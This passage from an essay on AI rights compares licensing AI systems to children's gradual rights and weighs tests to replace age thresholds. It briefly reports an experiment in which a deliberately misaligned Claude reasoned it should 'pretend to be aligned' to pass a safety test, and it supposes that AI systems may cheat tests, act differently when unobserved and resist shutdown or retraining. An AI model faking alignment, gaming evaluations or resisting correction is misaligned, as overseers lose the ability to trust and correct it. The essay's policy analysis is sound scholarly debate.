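Alexander and Simon would recognise rights only in AI systems that reliably act on moral principles and keep promises, so the most dangerous systems would probably have no rights to balance. That makes the off-switch easier to defend. But the proposal then offers nothing to the systems that Salib and Goldstein most want to bargain with, and those systems would have strong reasons to resist.

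### What could replace a birthday

An age threshold works for children because their minds mature over the same years in which they get to know the world. Gheaus separates the two processes by imagining people who come into existence with fully grown bodies and full powers of reason, but with no knowledge and no experience of making decisions. Gheaus thinks we would owe them information and chances to practise their judgement without much risk, and that for a while they would be entitled to protection from their own mistakes. They would therefore not have all the rights of existing adults, although they could reason just as well.

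Gheaus's example of newcomers isn't about AI, but it fits surprisingly well. A newly trained model can reason from its first day, so it isn't immature in the way a child is. Unlike the newcomers, it also starts with plenty of information, because it has learned from more text than anybody could read. But it may lack experience of a particular job, the people in it and how its own decisions turn out, so it might sign a dishonest landlord's lease even if it could explain every trick he uses.

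An inexperienced AI system needs supervised practice, while an incompetent one needs more training or an easier job. Waiting helps with neither problem, because a model stored on a disk for eighteen years learns nothing in that time. A legislature would have to check for abilities and experience directly, and which ones it should check for depends on the entitlement.

| Entitlement or duty | What could take the place of age | Main difficulty |
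|---|---|---|
| Claims against cruelty or deletion | Evidence that the system has interests | The theories of consciousness conflict |
| Duties to obey the law | Ability to find and apply the law, and somebody to pay if it fails | Understanding a law doesn't ensure obedience |
| Powers over contracts and money | A test at that kind of task, a supervised record, and assets or insurance | The system may behave differently when nobody is checking |
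| Immunity from being overruled or deleted | Alexander and Simon's criteria, which include autonomy, a lasting identity and keeping promises | Nobody has agreed how to measure them |

Somebody independent of the developer would have to run any test, because the developer has the most to gain or lose from the decision. The system might also try to cheat. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, which reasoned during a safety test that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed. Learner drivers also behave better with an examiner in the car, which is one reason for keeping their licences revocable.

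That suggests granting AI systems powers first and immunities last, as with children. But this order conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's argument, because earnings that the owner can take back at any time give an AI system no reason to remain peaceful. At least one immunity therefore has to come with the first power. The conflict is smaller if the first grants are small. The museum's agent could keep its £4,000 permanently but still need someone's approval for anything larger, much as an eight-year-old in Scotland can buy a comic but not a house.

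The comparison with children is limited because AI models can be copied. Each child comes of age individually, but if one copy of a model passes a test, a million others may be able to use the result the same day. Copying could quickly make up for inexperience, since a year of supervised practice by one copy could serve for all of them, but it would also repeat any mistake that the test had missed. Fines may also be less effective, because a fine that ruined one copy might not affect the others.

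Retraining is a further difficulty. A nineteen-year-old normally keeps the judgement she had at eighteen, but retraining may remove a model's abilities or change its goals, so its old test results should probably lapse. If they do, an owner could remove a system's powers by retraining it, so any immunity would have to cover retraining as well as deletion. Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to court-ordered psychiatric treatment, and want courts to examine it just as strictly. They don't say whether a system whose values had changed would still be bound by its earlier promises.

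The last difference is how unevenly AI systems' abilities develop. Children's abilities grow at different rates too, but a child who can manage a mortgage can nearly always buy a bus ticket. An AI system may draft a better contract than most lawyers but fail at a task that a ten-year-old finds easy. A single threshold like the age of majority would therefore make little sense for AI, even if someone found a good substitute for age. Powers would have to come one task at a time, like separate licences for motorcycles and lorries, and passing one test would be weak evidence that a system was ready for the next.
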